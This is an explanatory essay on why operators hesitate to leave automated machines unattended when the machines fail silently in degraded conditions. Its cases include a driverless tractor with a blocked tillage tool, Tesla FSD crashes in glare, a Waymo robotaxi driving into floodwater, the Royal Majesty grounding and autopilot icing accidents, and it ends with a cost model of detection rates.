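# Why operators distrust automation that misses degraded conditions, and how operational design domains respond

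## What it takes to leave a machine unattended

Unattended operation means running an automated machine without anyone watching it continuously, though the machine may alert someone when it needs help. The practice is decades old in closed settings. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) gives the example of driverless people movers and airport shuttles, which run on enclosed courses where barriers keep other traffic out. Unattended operation is harder on open ground because soil, weather and crops change while the machine works. The operator (the person or organisation that puts the machine to work and is responsible for the result) has to decide whether someone must watch it.

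A driverless tractor might be pulling a tillage tool, a frame of steel shanks that breaks up the soil before planting, when a rock or a stick lodges between two of the shanks. Soil catches on it and builds into a mound that the tool drags along. The tractor keeps driving, with its guidance still holding the planned line to within an inch and its cameras detecting no obstacle. By morning it has finished the field but left a strip of badly worked ground along most of the field's length.

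*Challenges in Off-Road Vehicle Autonomy* (Caudill, 2020), an article by a manager at the machinery maker CNH Industrial for the trade magazine CIOReview, calls this kind of blockage a common problem in tillage. It is hardly a problem with a person in the cab, who stops, loosens the obstruction and carries on. Caudill expects an unattended job to "come to a halt" because nobody is there to clear the stone. The case above, in which the tractor drives on, is worse and requires only the further assumption that nothing on the machine senses the state of the tool. *Machine-learned Tillage Plug Detection In An Autonomous Farming Vehicle* (Sharma, Elcano and colleagues, 2022), a patent application from the firm Blue River Technology, suggests that this assumption is plausible. It starts from automated tractors whose ploughs clog or lose parts during the work, and whose owners may monitor them to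 avoid badly tilled fields and damaged equipment.

### What the person in the cab does

Steering was the easy part to automate. Caudill writes that tractors have followed guidance lines hands-free since the 1990s, so evenly that an experienced observer can see in the finished field exactly where a human took the wheel. When he wrote, most of the machines people saw in the field still carried someone. He singled out two reasons: unanticipated events and fields without a dependable data connection.

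When the stone gets stuck, the person in the cab has to do more than steer. They notice a change, perhaps the mound in the mirror or the engine labouring. They judge whether the blockage will clear itself, since a clump of stalks may work free in another ten metres but a wedged rock probably won't. Then they stop, climb down and knock the stone loose. Caudill jokes that an unattended tractor would need an all-terrain robot with a small sledgehammer to do that last job.

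Over a working day, a tractor's driver was the only person watching the job and might be the first to notice that the tractor needed fuel or a repair, according to *Driverless Tractor for Hands-Off Farming*, an article from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME). In *Visual Information Requirements for Remotely Supervised Autonomous Agricultural Machines*, Edet and Mann (2020) observed a crop sprayer operator at work and identified nine zones that he looked at. He spent 39% of his time looking at the zone ahead of the machine.

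Edet and Mann then showed 29 participants ten video clips, shot from cameras on and around a sprayer, and asked what information they gained from each. From the forward view out of the cab, 48% answered that it was too windy to be spraying, while only 28% mentioned staying on track and 10% mentioned obstacles. From a view of the right-hand boom, the long arm that carries the spray nozzles, 38% reported that no nozzle was plugged. Edet and Mann also recorded what people would do with such information: lower the boom, increase the droplet size, clean the nozzles, stop for a leak, or decide whether to go on spraying. Experience seems to have mattered. For the forward view, the answers listed for people with less than five years' experience are turning, speed and the track, while wind appears in the lists for the more experienced groups. The percentages are rough because the group was small and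 was responding to clips. Still, a sprayer that only follows its line would carry on in wind strong enough to ruin the job, because the wind doesn't affect its steering.

In Farmtario's *Tillage implements equipped with depth sensor*, a John Deere speaker describes the task in similar terms, explaining that autonomy means automating every decision the operator would have faced, as well as the driving. How much of this a machine covers may vary. AgriNews (2025) reported on a John Deere tillage system with 16 cameras, which lets a farmer start the tractor, go home, sleep through the night and wake to a field ready for planting. The company's speaker described the cameras as a replacement for the person in the cab and said their job was to detect obstacles. Detecting a deer in the tractor's path is a different task from detecting a rock wedged in the tool behind it, even if the same cameras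 are used for both.

### Attended, remotely supervised, unattended

In attended operation, a person stays with the machine and watches it work, whether or not they touch the controls. In remotely supervised operation, the person watches through video and instrument readings and can step in from a distance. In unattended operation, nobody watches continuously, though someone may still be on call.

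Remote supervision and unattended running are easy to confuse because both can use the same equipment. In TechRadar's *The rise of the autonomous farm*, a John Deere manager describes a farmer who starts a job from an app, checks live video when he wants to, adjusts the speed, and gets a notification if the system detects an obstacle, an anomaly in the quality of the work or a problem with the machine's health. The farmer is supervising if he keeps watching the video, but the machine is unattended if he goes to bed with the phone on the nightstand.

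The difference between supervising a machine and leaving it unattended is who has to notice trouble first. SAE International makes the same distinction for road vehicles, between monitoring and "receptivity". For example, a person can become aware of a ringing telephone without having been monitoring it. Someone who is monitoring a machine can catch a problem that no sensor has picked up. Someone who is only receptive depends on the machine to detect the problem and send a signal, unless the trouble is too obvious for anyone present to miss, such as a burst tyre.

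Calls for help can work well when the machine detects its trouble. In one of SAE International's examples, a driverless vehicle stops for a large object in its lane. A remote assistant looks through the vehicle's cameras, recognises an empty bag and instructs the vehicle to proceed. Nobody had to watch the vehicle before it stopped. The tractor with the stone in its tool doesn't detect the problem, so it sends no call to the sleeping farmer.

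Even when a machine detects a problem, its alert may not reach anyone. If the tractor meets a deer where there is no signal, Caudill points out, the alert never goes out, and the operator can't tell why the tractor stopped. Repairing a machine from a distance is harder still. Getting help to the field is, in his words, "either easy or a two-day adventure", and nobody is likely to be near the large remote fields of western Nebraska, eastern Ukraine or Australia, where unattended work would pay best. Unattended operation can therefore still involve people. Ezeagba, Glazebrook and Mann (2025), in *Perception of bimodal warning cues during remote supervision of autonomous agricultural machines*, expect even fully autonomous farm machines to need human supervisors who monitor and troubleshoot failures. The practical question is how far an operator can cut the monitoring and keep only the troubleshooting.

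For cars and trucks, SAE International sorts automation into six levels, 0 to 5, according to who holds these duties. At Levels 1 and 2, a driver supervises throughout. At Level 3, the system does all the driving and checks for its own limits, but a person must be ready to take over when alerted. At Levels 4 and 5, the system also responds to faults and to conditions outside its design, which is called the fallback, and no user has to supervise. The levels describe assigned duties, so a Level 1 driver who ignores the road is still responsible for watching it. They apply only to road vehicles, so a tractor in a field has no official SAE level. Farm machinery has a separate ISO standard, *Agricultural machinery and tractors — Safety of partially automated, semi-autonomous and autonomous machinery* (2024), whose title indicates different categories.

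### Degraded conditions, faults and insufficiencies

A degraded condition is a state of the machine or its surroundings in which the machine can no longer do its task as safely or as well as its makers intended. The stone in the tillage tool may endanger nobody, but it spoils the work, so it counts. Too much wind at the sprayer is a degraded condition in the surroundings, and the clogged shanks are one in the machine.

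Conditions can degrade gradually. *Plugging Control For An Agricultural Implement*, a CNH Industrial patent application (Schoeny, Stanhope and Landolt, 2020), uses "plugging" for conditions ranging from a build-up of crop residue, through a disc that turns only partly, to a disc that has stopped turning. A little residue is normal, but at some point in that range a planter stops opening or closing its furrow properly, and someone has to decide where that point is.

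Degraded conditions also differ in their cause, which affects what a machine can detect about itself. A fault occurs when a part breaks or stops working to its specification. On a tillage tool, for example, a sweep (the blade at the foot of a shank) can work loose and stay behind in the soil, where, as Sharma and colleagues note, it may damage the next vehicle to pass.

A functional insufficiency occurs when every part works as built but the design is inadequate for the conditions. The software company itemis gives the example of a camera that fails to detect an obstacle in low sun. A technician who tested the camera later that day would find no fault. The term comes from road vehicles, where ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022) covers hazards from functional insufficiencies and leaves faults to a separate set of standards, ISO 26262. It also distinguishes insufficient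 performance, which fits the camera in low sun, from an insufficient specification, where the designers left something out of their description of what the system should do.

The blocked tool is a case of insufficient specification, if we stretch the term a little to cover bad work as well as danger. The tractor's engine, guidance and cameras all function, and the shanks are intact, but nobody gave the machine the task of checking whether soil still flows between the shanks.

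A machine that checks only for broken parts will miss this. *Review of Technologies, Regulations and Operating Standards* (Baillie, Torrance and colleagues, 2020), an Australian study of driverless farm machinery, reproduces the researcher Blackmore's 2002 list of behaviours that a driverless tractor needs. One is a self-check that runs constantly in the background, compares the tractor's parameters with their normal values and reports abnormalities. It could catch a failing pump, but it would catch the stone only if the designers had included a quantity that the stone changes, such as the force it takes to pull the tool.

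### The claim and the proposed remedy

This section examines the claim that operators will not leave a machine unattended if it carries on as normal in degraded conditions. Someone must still watch for trouble the machine cannot detect, so the automation takes over only the steering.

This claim is about reliance, meaning what operators do with a machine, not how much they trust it. A farmer may think highly of the tractor's driving and still stay in the cab.

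The proposed remedy starts with the machine's makers writing down the conditions they designed it for, called its operational design domain (ODD). For the tractor, these might include how wet the soil can be, how much dust the cameras can tolerate, and how much build-up the tool can carry before the work suffers. Agni Biswas, a control engineer at Danfoss Power Solutions, told an industry panel reported by iVT International that finding the conditions under which something will fail is a bigger challenge than making it work.

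Next, the machine has to detect when conditions cross one of those limits. For the blocked tool, Sharma and colleagues propose filming the pattern the plough leaves in the soil and using a trained model to recognize when that pattern comes from a clogged plough.

Finally, the machine has to respond safely when no one is present. The tractor pauses so that someone can come and clear the blockage. The operator can then sleep until the phone rings, provided that the limits on the list are right and the alert gets through.

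## Silent failure: carrying on as normal in degraded conditions

A machine fails silently when it carries on as normal in a degraded condition, without an effective warning or change in what it does. An example is a tractor that drags a mound of soil across the field all night.

The word "effective" makes the category wider than the name "silent failure" suggests. A machine may flash a small light in an empty cab, or slow a little before driving into a flood, and leave its operator no better off than if it had done nothing. The word also makes the category's boundary less clear, because whether a warning works depends on who is there to receive it, and a chime that would alert a driver in the seat won't reach a farmer in bed.

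Suppose the tractor had a sensor that measured the pull on its hitch. If the pull rose too high, the tractor could stop and call the farmer, who would lose some hours of work but would know about the blockage. Or it could carry on at half speed and send him a message, and he could decide whether to accept the delay. Neither case would be a silent failure, even though the field would be unfinished in the morning.

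An ordinary error in good conditions is a different problem. On a clear day, with a clean lens, the tractor's software might mistake a grey fence post for a shadow and drive into it. The tractor gives no warning, but conditions have not deteriorated. Specifying the conditions in which the tractor may work would not have prevented the collision, because the tractor was well within them. The maker has to improve the software or accept the error rate.

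An ordinary error and a silent failure can look the same from outside. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) describes a Tesla that drove through cones and flares on a closed Californian freeway just before midnight on 13 October 2026 and hit a parked patrol car, seriously injuring two officers. The driver reportedly told investigators that he had been asleep with the car's driving software engaged. Investigators had not confirmed that the software was active or established that darkness or the flares impaired the cameras. Only the car's data could show whether the flares dazzled the cameras, which would probably make this a silent failure, or the software made an ordinary error despite a good view of the patrol car.

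### Glare, fog and dust

The most direct kind of silent failure occurs when automation doesn't detect the degraded condition, or detects it too late. US regulators are investigating whether Tesla's driving software fails this way.

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, steers, brakes and accelerates, but the driver must keep watching the road and be ready to intervene. Land Line's *Tesla 'self-driving' feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation* places it at Level 2, so it does not operate unattended. It is relevant here because Tesla designed it to detect when it can no longer see properly, which any unattended machine would also need to do.

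In mid-2021 Tesla began to drop radar and rely on cameras alone. At the same time it developed what the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) calls a degradation detection system, which is supposed to recognise when the cameras' view has deteriorated and alert the driver. NHTSA opened an inquiry in October 2024 after four crash reports. On 18 March 2026 it upgraded the inquiry to an engineering analysis, EA26002, covering an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) gives the reasons for the upgrade.

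NHTSA lists nine crashes. In those it has reviewed, Tesla's FSD software either did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, such as glare or airborne dust, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. NHTSA found further crashes in Tesla's responses, and in each, FSD had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

That last finding suggests how such a crash could unfold. A car follows another towards a low sun. Glare washes out part of the camera image, and the software stops recognising the car ahead. The path-planning software may then treat the road as empty and not slow the car down. The driver feels the speed and steering hold steady, as normal. Preventing a crash then depends on the degradation detector, which has to detect the camera's loss of vision partly from that camera's own output.

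Late detection can be nearly as bad as none. At 65 mph a car covers about 29 metres a second, and a hard stop on a dry road takes roughly 60 metres. An alert two seconds before the car reaches a stationary obstacle leaves 58 metres, which is too little even for a driver who brakes at once. NHTSA has published no such timings for the nine crashes, but it requested them from Tesla in a letter of 2 July, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). It asked how long the software takes to recognise a condition after it comes into view, how long it then takes to alert the driver, and how long the driver has after the alert before the system disengages. It also asked Tesla to describe any reduced visibility conditions that the system cannot recognise.

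News accounts differ on how many people were hurt. FOX 13 Seattle's *NHTSA heightens investigation into Tesla's driver-assistance system*, citing Reuters, reports a deadly crash and two other crashes with injuries. NHTSA's table lists two injury incidents but only one injury, along with one fatal incident and one death. The agency most likely counted the fatal crash as one of the two injury incidents, which would leave one person dead and one injured. This fits *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare*, a CarComplaints.com article, which says that in one of the original four crashes a Tesla Model Y struck and killed a pedestrian, and that one other report alleged an injury.

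Tesla started work on an improved detector on 28 June 2024, the day after it submitted its report on the fatal crash of November 2023. Tesla's analysis found that the update might have affected, though not necessarily prevented, three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it at the time. NHTSA's concern covers the updated system as well as the original. In March the agency did not know when the update had reached customers or which cars had it.

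Tesla can argue that it tells drivers to pay attention and intervene when necessary, and that a driver who does so should see the glare too. In the summary that closed the earlier inquiry, NHTSA also cites an April 2025 earnings call at which Tesla announced a "direct photon-counting" capability that, according to the company, eliminates the effect of glare on its cameras. But some of Tesla's public statements fit less well with a product that needs close supervision. In its July letter, the agency asked whether several of them were accurate, including Elon Musk's post that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions", a reply to someone who had written that it struggles in fog, rain and direct sunlight.

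Nine crashes do not give a failure rate, because a detector that alerts the driver in time usually leaves no crash to report. Some failures may also be missing, since NHTSA believes that gaps in Tesla's data may have led to under-reporting. Calculating the rate requires counts of how often the detector caught a degraded condition and how often it missed one. NHTSA requested these counts in July, with a reply due by 12 August. The public may not see them, as Land Line found that nearly all of the 55 documents on the investigation's page were either fully redacted or contained Tesla's requests for redaction.

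NHTSA has not ruled that FSD has a defect. Transport Topics' *NHTSA Escalates Safety Probe of Tesla's 'Full Self-Driving'* reports that the upgrade to an engineering analysis means the agency has found enough to suggest a real and significant problem, and could give it a basis for seeking a recall. Digital Trends' coverage after the October crash still described the investigation as a probe and reported no finding.

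Besides asking about detection, NHTSA's July letter covers the alerts. In 2024 Tesla changed the colour of its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime. NHTSA wants to know why, and whether Tesla tested the effect on drivers. Tesla may have had good reasons, such as too many false alarms. But without the chime, a driver who has glanced away can miss the alert.

### A car that detected the flood and drove in

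On 20 April 2026, in heavy rain in San Antonio, an empty driverless car run by Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. In its recall notice to NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo reported that the car had detected the water and described the flood as "potentially untraversable". The car went ahead at reduced speed, and the water washed it into Salado Creek, according to Texas Public Radio's *Waymo recalls almost 3,800 robotaxis after flooding incident in San Antonio* (2026). Nobody was hurt.

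Waymo restricted its service the same day, and four days later its Safety Board decided to recall 3,791 vehicles. The Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars after some failed to avoid flooded roads* gives the filing date as 30 April, while NHTSA's acknowledgement, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), gives it as 1 May. Waymo estimated that all the recalled vehicles had the defect, as one would expect of a functional insufficiency in cars that run the same kind of software.

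According to Waymo, the defect is that on higher-speed roads, a car may slow but not stop when it detects a flooded lane that it might be unable to cross. The company gave no cause. One plausible explanation is that the software treated a possible flood as a large puddle, because most standing water on a road is shallow and a car should slow down for it rather than stop.

There is a case for calling this a silent failure, even though the car slowed down. Slowing down helps against skidding and spray but does little for a car in water deep and fast enough to carry it away. Waymo's chronology also includes no call for help before the car went in. A person watching the speed readout would have seen a car driving carefully, which is arguably more reassuring than a car that hadn't reacted at all.

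Better sensing alone would not have kept this car out of the creek. By Waymo's account, the car could already detect floodwaters in April. Yet KSAT's *Waymo launches fully autonomous ride-hailing service in San Antonio* (2026) lists that ability among the software updates Waymo made before resuming service there in September. Perhaps the new software is better at judging depth, or perhaps the summary is imprecise.

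Waymo's interim remedy changed its maps and tightened its weather rules to keep cars away from fast roads when they were likely to flood, but it did not change how the cars respond to water. This works as long as the forecast and the map are right, and it did not work everywhere. CBS News' *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding* lists San Antonio, Atlanta, Austin, Dallas and Houston as cities where the cars had trouble avoiding flooded streets and Waymo paused service in May. Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck on flooded streets* (2026) reports that a car in Atlanta drove into a flooded street after the company issued its update.

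On 18 November 2026 heavy rain flooded parts of San Francisco. One Waymo car blocked a flooded intersection beside the Panhandle, a city park, and another sat disabled in the water on Bayshore Boulevard. It is unclear from the news reports whether the software stopped the cars because it detected that the water was too deep, or the water itself stopped them. If the software stopped them, the failure was no longer silent, which is some improvement even though the stops were inconvenient. If the cars drove in and stalled, little had changed since April.

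Five days later Waymo suspended its Bay Area service at four in the morning, ahead of forecast storms. "Operating responsibly means knowing when to stay off the roads", the company wrote in a blog post quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026). The company made that judgement from a forecast, after several days of talks with the city, so it did not depend on a car detecting floodwater on the road.

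Failures of sensing and failures of response can also occur together. In July Waymo filed another recall because its cars might enter freeway construction zones and drive through them at speed. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), this could happen because a car fails to recognise the zone or gives too much priority to avoiding some other hazard. A camera upgrade would address only the failure to recognise the zone.

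### A warning that nobody noticed: the Royal Majesty

The cruise ship Royal Majesty left Bermuda for Boston at noon on 9 June 1995 with 1,509 people aboard. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the voyage in its 1997 report on the ship's grounding.

Less than an hour after departure, the cable to the ship's GPS antenna came loose. The receiver lost the satellites and switched to dead reckoning, estimating the ship's position from its last known position, compass heading and measured speed. This estimate did not account for wind and current, which push a ship sideways even when its bow points in the right direction.

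The receiver signalled the change with a chirp lasting about a second, and from then on its small screen displayed "DR", for dead reckoning, and "SOL", meaning it had no valid satellite solution. Both were in much smaller characters than the latitude and longitude. Successive officers came on watch, read the latitude and longitude, and missed the letters beside them.

The autopilot did not respond to the signs of failure either. It steered by the receiver's positions, which kept arriving in the usual format. A status code marked the data as invalid, but the designers had not made the autopilot act on that code. As a cross-check, the autopilot kept its own dead-reckoned position and would raise an alarm if the GPS position moved too far from it. But with the antenna cable loose, both positions came from the same compass and the same speed measurement, so they continued to agree until the ship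 reached the shoal.

The officers regularly plotted the ship's position, but they took it from the GPS receiver. Comparing it with Loran-C, a separate radio navigation system working on the same bridge, would have exposed the error. The officers also had chances to catch the error as they passed buoys near the coast. As the ship neared the traffic lanes off Massachusetts, an officer saw a radar echo about where he expected a particular buoy, but it came from a different buoy, and he mistook one for the other. The officer on the next watch did not see the next buoy but told the master that he had.

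At 22:25 on 10 June, the ship ran onto Rose and Crown Shoal, about 10 miles east of Nantucket and 17 miles from where the officers believed they were. About 34 hours had passed since the cable came loose. The ship had drifted off course by an average of half a mile an hour, too slowly for anyone on a large ship to feel. Nobody was injured, and the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

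In its probable cause, the NTSB listed the officers' overreliance on the automation first, but it also blamed the cruise line's training and the design of the bridge equipment. The design deserves a good share of the blame. A one-second chirp is useful only if somebody is close enough to hear it and knows what it means. After the chirp, a pair of abbreviations was all that distinguished a position accurate to within a few hundred metres from one that was miles out.

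Keeping a person on watch does not necessarily solve the problem. The Royal Majesty had someone on watch on the bridge for the whole voyage, but they were monitoring the same faulty position that the autopilot was using.

### Automation that hides the trouble by correcting for it

In 1990, when pilots and researchers were debating whether flight decks had become too automated, the cognitive scientist Donald Norman argued in *The "Problem" with Automation* that the problem was poor feedback rather than too much automation. He thought automation had become good enough to take over control from people but still did not keep them well informed about what it was doing.

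One of his cases is a China Airlines Boeing 747 that lost power in its outer right engine over the Pacific in 1985. An aircraft with a weak engine on one side tends to turn and roll towards that side. The autopilot countered this by holding the control wheel to the left, and as the airspeed fell it had to turn the wheel further to keep the wings near level. The crew, busy with the engine, saw the aircraft flying roughly straight. When the captain disconnected the autopilot to lower the nose, the correction ended and the aircraft rolled to the right. It fell more than 30,000 feet before the crew recovered it. Everyone survived, but two people were seriously injured.

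The autopilot kept correcting to the left without alerting the captain. Norman asks the reader to imagine the same flight with a human first officer at the controls. The first officer would have felt the wheel creeping over and probably remarked that it was odd to have to keep adding left. The captain would then have known about the trouble while it was still small.

If Norman is right, designers don't have to choose between more automation and less, because they can build automation that reports unusual effort before it reaches its limits. He did not think this would be easy, since pilots already had plenty of alarms and a machine that reported every small correction would soon distract them. He wanted feedback more like the remarks of a good colleague, quiet but frequent enough to keep pilots informed. To provide it, the machine needs a standard for which corrections are normal, and that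 is much harder to design than the corrections themselves.

The 747's autopilot kept the captain from feeling a force on the control wheel, which he could have noticed without looking for it. The instruments still displayed the falling airspeed and growing bank, and the NTSB attributed the accident mainly to the captain's failure to monitor them while he dealt with the engine. That is a reasonable objection to Norman's reading, but a busy pilot can more easily miss an instrument reading because he has to look for it.

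Ice produces the same pattern with less margin for error. Comair Flight 3272, a twin-propeller Embraer, was descending towards Detroit on 9 January 1997 with the autopilot on. The NTSB concluded in its accident report that a thin, rough layer of ice had probably built up on the wings, perhaps too thin for the pilots to notice. The ice reduced lift and raised the speed at which the wings would stall. Air traffic control had asked the crew to slow down, and the aircraft had little speed to spare when it began a left turn.

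The left bank grew steeper than the autopilot had commanded. The autopilot turned the wheel to the right to reduce it, but the bank kept growing. At about 45 degrees, the autopilot reached a built-in limit and disconnected, which suddenly released the correction and left the pilots with an aircraft already close to a stall. The aircraft rolled further and dived into a field near Monroe, Michigan, killing all 29 people on board.

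The autopilot did not cause the ice, and the NTSB directed its main criticism at the Federal Aviation Administration's standards for flight in icing. But it also judged that a pilot flying by hand would probably have noticed that he had to push the wheel further and further to the right just to hold an ordinary left turn, and that he could have added speed in time. This judgement is less certain than the recorded control positions because it concerns a flight that never took place. It is still persuasive, because the recorded control movements are the ones the pilot would have had to make by hand.

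A tractor's speed control can mask a blockage in a similar way. Many tractors hold a set speed by giving the engine more fuel when the load rises. A driver in the cab hears the engine labour as soil piles up against the tool, but a farmer checking the app at home sees a steady speed on a straight line. Better speed control makes the speed look even steadier. The increase in fuel use would reveal the blockage.

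### Literal-minded machines

In *Joint Cognitive Systems* (2006), David Woods and Erik Hollnagel give a more general account of these cases. They describe automated systems as literal-minded, meaning that a system acts on its model of the world but cannot detect whether that model fits its current situation. When it doesn't fit, the system keeps taking actions that would be right if the model were accurate.

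The Royal Majesty's autopilot is a clear example, because every steering command would have been correct if the ship had been where the receiver placed it. The tractor is a similar case, since its model leaves out the soil between the shanks. The account fits the Waymo car less well. The car's model included water, and even a flag that the water might be impassable, but the car had no rule requiring it to stop in response to the flag.

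A machine can sometimes detect a mismatch. The Comair autopilot did so crudely when the bank passed its limit. The Royal Majesty's autopilot had an alarm designed for this purpose, and it would probably have worked if the second position had come from Loran-C, which did not depend on the broken antenna cable. But such an alarm is itself part of the model. Like the self-check on Blackmore's list for driverless tractors, it covers only the quantities its designers included, and it also needs an independent way to measure them.

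Woods contrasts such machines with people, who are sensitive to context and have a stake in the outcome. A farmer who has never seen a particular kind of blockage may still notice that the ground behind the tool looks wrong. People do this unreliably, as with the officer who accepted the wrong buoy, and they do it worse when they can see the world only through the machine's display. The second officer on the Royal Majesty did not check a working Loran-C set on the same bridge.

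## The argument that operators will not leave such a machine alone

A tractor working unattended will run into trouble sooner or later, and if nobody notices, the farmer may find a strip of ruined ground in the morning. If the tractor doesn't detect the trouble itself, a person has to watch for it. But a person who has to watch the tractor all night gains little from not having to steer it, so a careful operator stays with the machine or doesn't buy it.

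The argument holds up fairly well for the tractor with the blocked tool, but less well for other work. It also assumes that operators know what their machines miss, which is hard when a machine fails silently.

### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

"I trust that tractor" can mean that a farmer thinks well of it, or that he is about to go to bed and leave it running. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of the research, calls the attitude trust and the behavior reliance. It defines trust as the attitude that an agent (a person or a machine) will help someone achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. An operator may trust an automatic controller and still work by hand because switching it on takes more effort than it saves. It seems just as likely that a farmer with two fields to finish before the rain would leave a tractor running unattended even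 though he doesn't much trust it.

In *Humans and Automation* (1997), Parasuraman and Riley named two ways reliance goes wrong. Misuse is relying on automation too much, so that people monitor it badly or let it bias their decisions, and disuse is neglecting automation that would have helped. Lee and See count the Royal Majesty's crew as a case of misuse, and paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers as a case of disuse. A farmer who sits up all night with a tractor that misses most blockages is doing neither, though it would be disuse if the tractor could reliably call him.

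Calibrated trust matches what the machine can do. Lee and See add the idea of temporal specificity, which is how closely a person's trust follows moment-to-moment changes in the machine's ability. A farmer whose trust has high temporal specificity relies on the tractor over dry stubble at noon and stops relying on it when the dust rises. To make that change, he needs some sign that conditions are different, and a machine that carries on as normal doesn't provide one. His trust can therefore be about right over the season but badly wrong on the one night when the stone gets stuck.

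Trustworthiness is a property of the machine and doesn't depend on whether people trust it. In *Trust, Trustworthiness, and Assurance of AI and Autonomy*, a paper from the Institute for Defense Analyses, a US research non-profit, Tate (2021) calls a system trustworthy if it dependably does its job well, avoids undesirable behavior, and gets used correctly by the people it is meant to work with. The last requirement excludes some machines that work perfectly in theory. Tate's example is a self-driving car that sometimes needs a person to take sudden, decisive action after hours of boredom.

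Tate also points out that early engineers often found it easier to build a bridge than to know how much weight it would carry. Farm machinery may be similar. A maker could have a good blockage detector in production long before anyone knows what share of blockages it misses.

### What detection is worth

That share determines whether the farmer saves money by leaving the tractor unattended. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose that an hour of the farmer's time is worth 30 dollars and that the tool blocks once in every 50 hours of work. A blockage that the tractor detects costs 100 dollars in delay, while one that it misses costs 5,000 dollars in ruined ground and damage to the tool. Suppose also that a person who stays with the tractor always prevents the loss.

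If a tractor detects no blockages, leaving it alone costs the farmer an average of 5,000 dollars every 50 hours, or 100 dollars an hour. That is more than the 30 dollars an hour saved in labour, so the farmer should stay. If the tractor detects nine blockages in ten, the average blockage costs 590 dollars (nine-tenths of 100 plus one-tenth of 5,000), or 11.80 dollars an hour. Leaving the tractor alone then saves the farmer 18.20 dollars an hour after blockage costs.

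For any detection rate *d*, the expected cost in dollars an hour is

(100*d* + 5,000(1 − *d*)) / 50 = 100 − 98*d*

so each percentage point of detection is worth 98 cents an hour. Leaving pays once this cost drops below the 30 dollars of labour saved, which happens when *d* is above about 71%.

| Blockages detected | Expected cost of trouble (dollars an hour) | Gain from leaving (dollars an hour) |
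|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100.00 | −70.00 |
| 50% | 51.00 | −21.00 |
| 71.4% | about 30 | about 0 |
| 90% | 11.80 | 18.20 |
| 99% | 2.98 | 27.02 |

On these numbers, even a detector that misses more than a quarter of all blockages would be good enough for the farmer to go to bed. The result depends heavily on the cost of a miss. If a missed blockage wrecked the tool in planting season and cost 50,000 dollars, the detector would have to catch 97% of blockages to break even. The calculation also leaves out unnecessary stops, which waste time.

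The bigger difficulty is that the farmer doesn't know *d*. He can expect about six blockages in a 300-hour season. Suppose the tractor misses exactly one of them. A tractor that detects 90% of blockages has a 35% chance of producing that record, and one that detects 60% has a 19% chance. He should leave the first machine alone and stay with the second, but a whole season has barely helped him tell which one he owns. *Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse* (2002) treats misuse and disuse as wrong choices between automated and manual operation, and lists inaccurate estimates of the value of each option among the causes. Even a conscientious farmer is likely to make an inaccurate estimate from six blockages.

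### When nobody has to notice

An operator can leave a machine unattended, even if it doesn't detect problems, when those problems are cheap or rare. With the same labour cost, leaving the tractor pays even without detection if a missed blockage costs less than 1,500 dollars, or if blockages happen less than once in about 167 hours. If a robot mower skips a patch of lawn, for example, the owner sees the long grass the next day and sends the mower out again.

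Fences can also make recognition unnecessary. A robot arm in a locked cage doesn't need to recognise a person, because no person can get near it. *Evidence of Safety in Autonomous and Highly-Automated Agricultural Machines*, a presentation by John Shutske, a farm safety specialist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, reports that manufacturers first put their automated machines in protected zones, which were often inaccessible to people. Construction and mining companies began with slow, controlled trials of tethered machines in tightly defined spaces. On a farm, though, a fence protects only against injury, and a tractor in a fenced field can still drag a mound of soil from one end to the other.

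Insurance would spread the 5,000-dollar losses over many farmers but wouldn't reduce the average loss. If the tractor detected no blockages, an insurer would have to charge at least 100 dollars an hour to cover the losses, and the farmer would be paying that to save 30. Insurance would help a farmer whose tractor detects enough blockages that leaving it alone saves money on average, but who couldn't absorb a bad month. The insurer would also take over the job of estimating *d*, and would have more than six blockages a year to estimate it from.

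A machine can also do better than people overall and still miss particular conditions. Kusano and colleagues (2025), a team at Waymo, compared the crashes of its driverless cars over 56.7 million miles with an estimate for human drivers in the same cities. They calculated that the cars had 85% fewer crashes involving a suspected serious injury or worse. These are the company's own figures, and they depend on the choice of human benchmark. But even if they are right, they are compatible with what happened in San Antonio, because flooded fast roads account for so few of the miles that they hardly affect the total.

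Waymo is therefore a partial counterexample. It operates its own cars, and after April 2026 it knew they might drive into floodwater, but it did not put people back in the driver's seat. It kept the cars away from roads likely to flood and later suspended service ahead of storms. The average crash rate is a reason to run the cars without drivers, but it isn't enough to decide whether to run them in heavy rain on a particular night. For that decision, Waymo needed to know about the specific risk of floodwater, which it had learned about from an accident.

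### What a watcher gains, and what a watcher misses

Farmers bought hands-free guidance while still sitting in the cab, which counts against the argument's further claim that automation is worth little to someone who has to keep watching. Lisa Jackson, a vice-president at CNH Industrial, writes in iVT International that they bought it because it reduced fatigue and overlapping passes, and that it is now standard practice. Her company sells such systems, but her explanation is plausible.

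Automation can improve the work without making it easier. In 2026, the US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory (USAARL) reported an experiment in which participants worked with automation that was either 70% or 90% reliable. The researchers measured how long each person left it switched on. A 10% increase in use was associated with a 1.06-point rise in the task score, but use had no detectable effect on how heavy the workload felt to participants. A farmer might likewise get straighter rows without saving any time.

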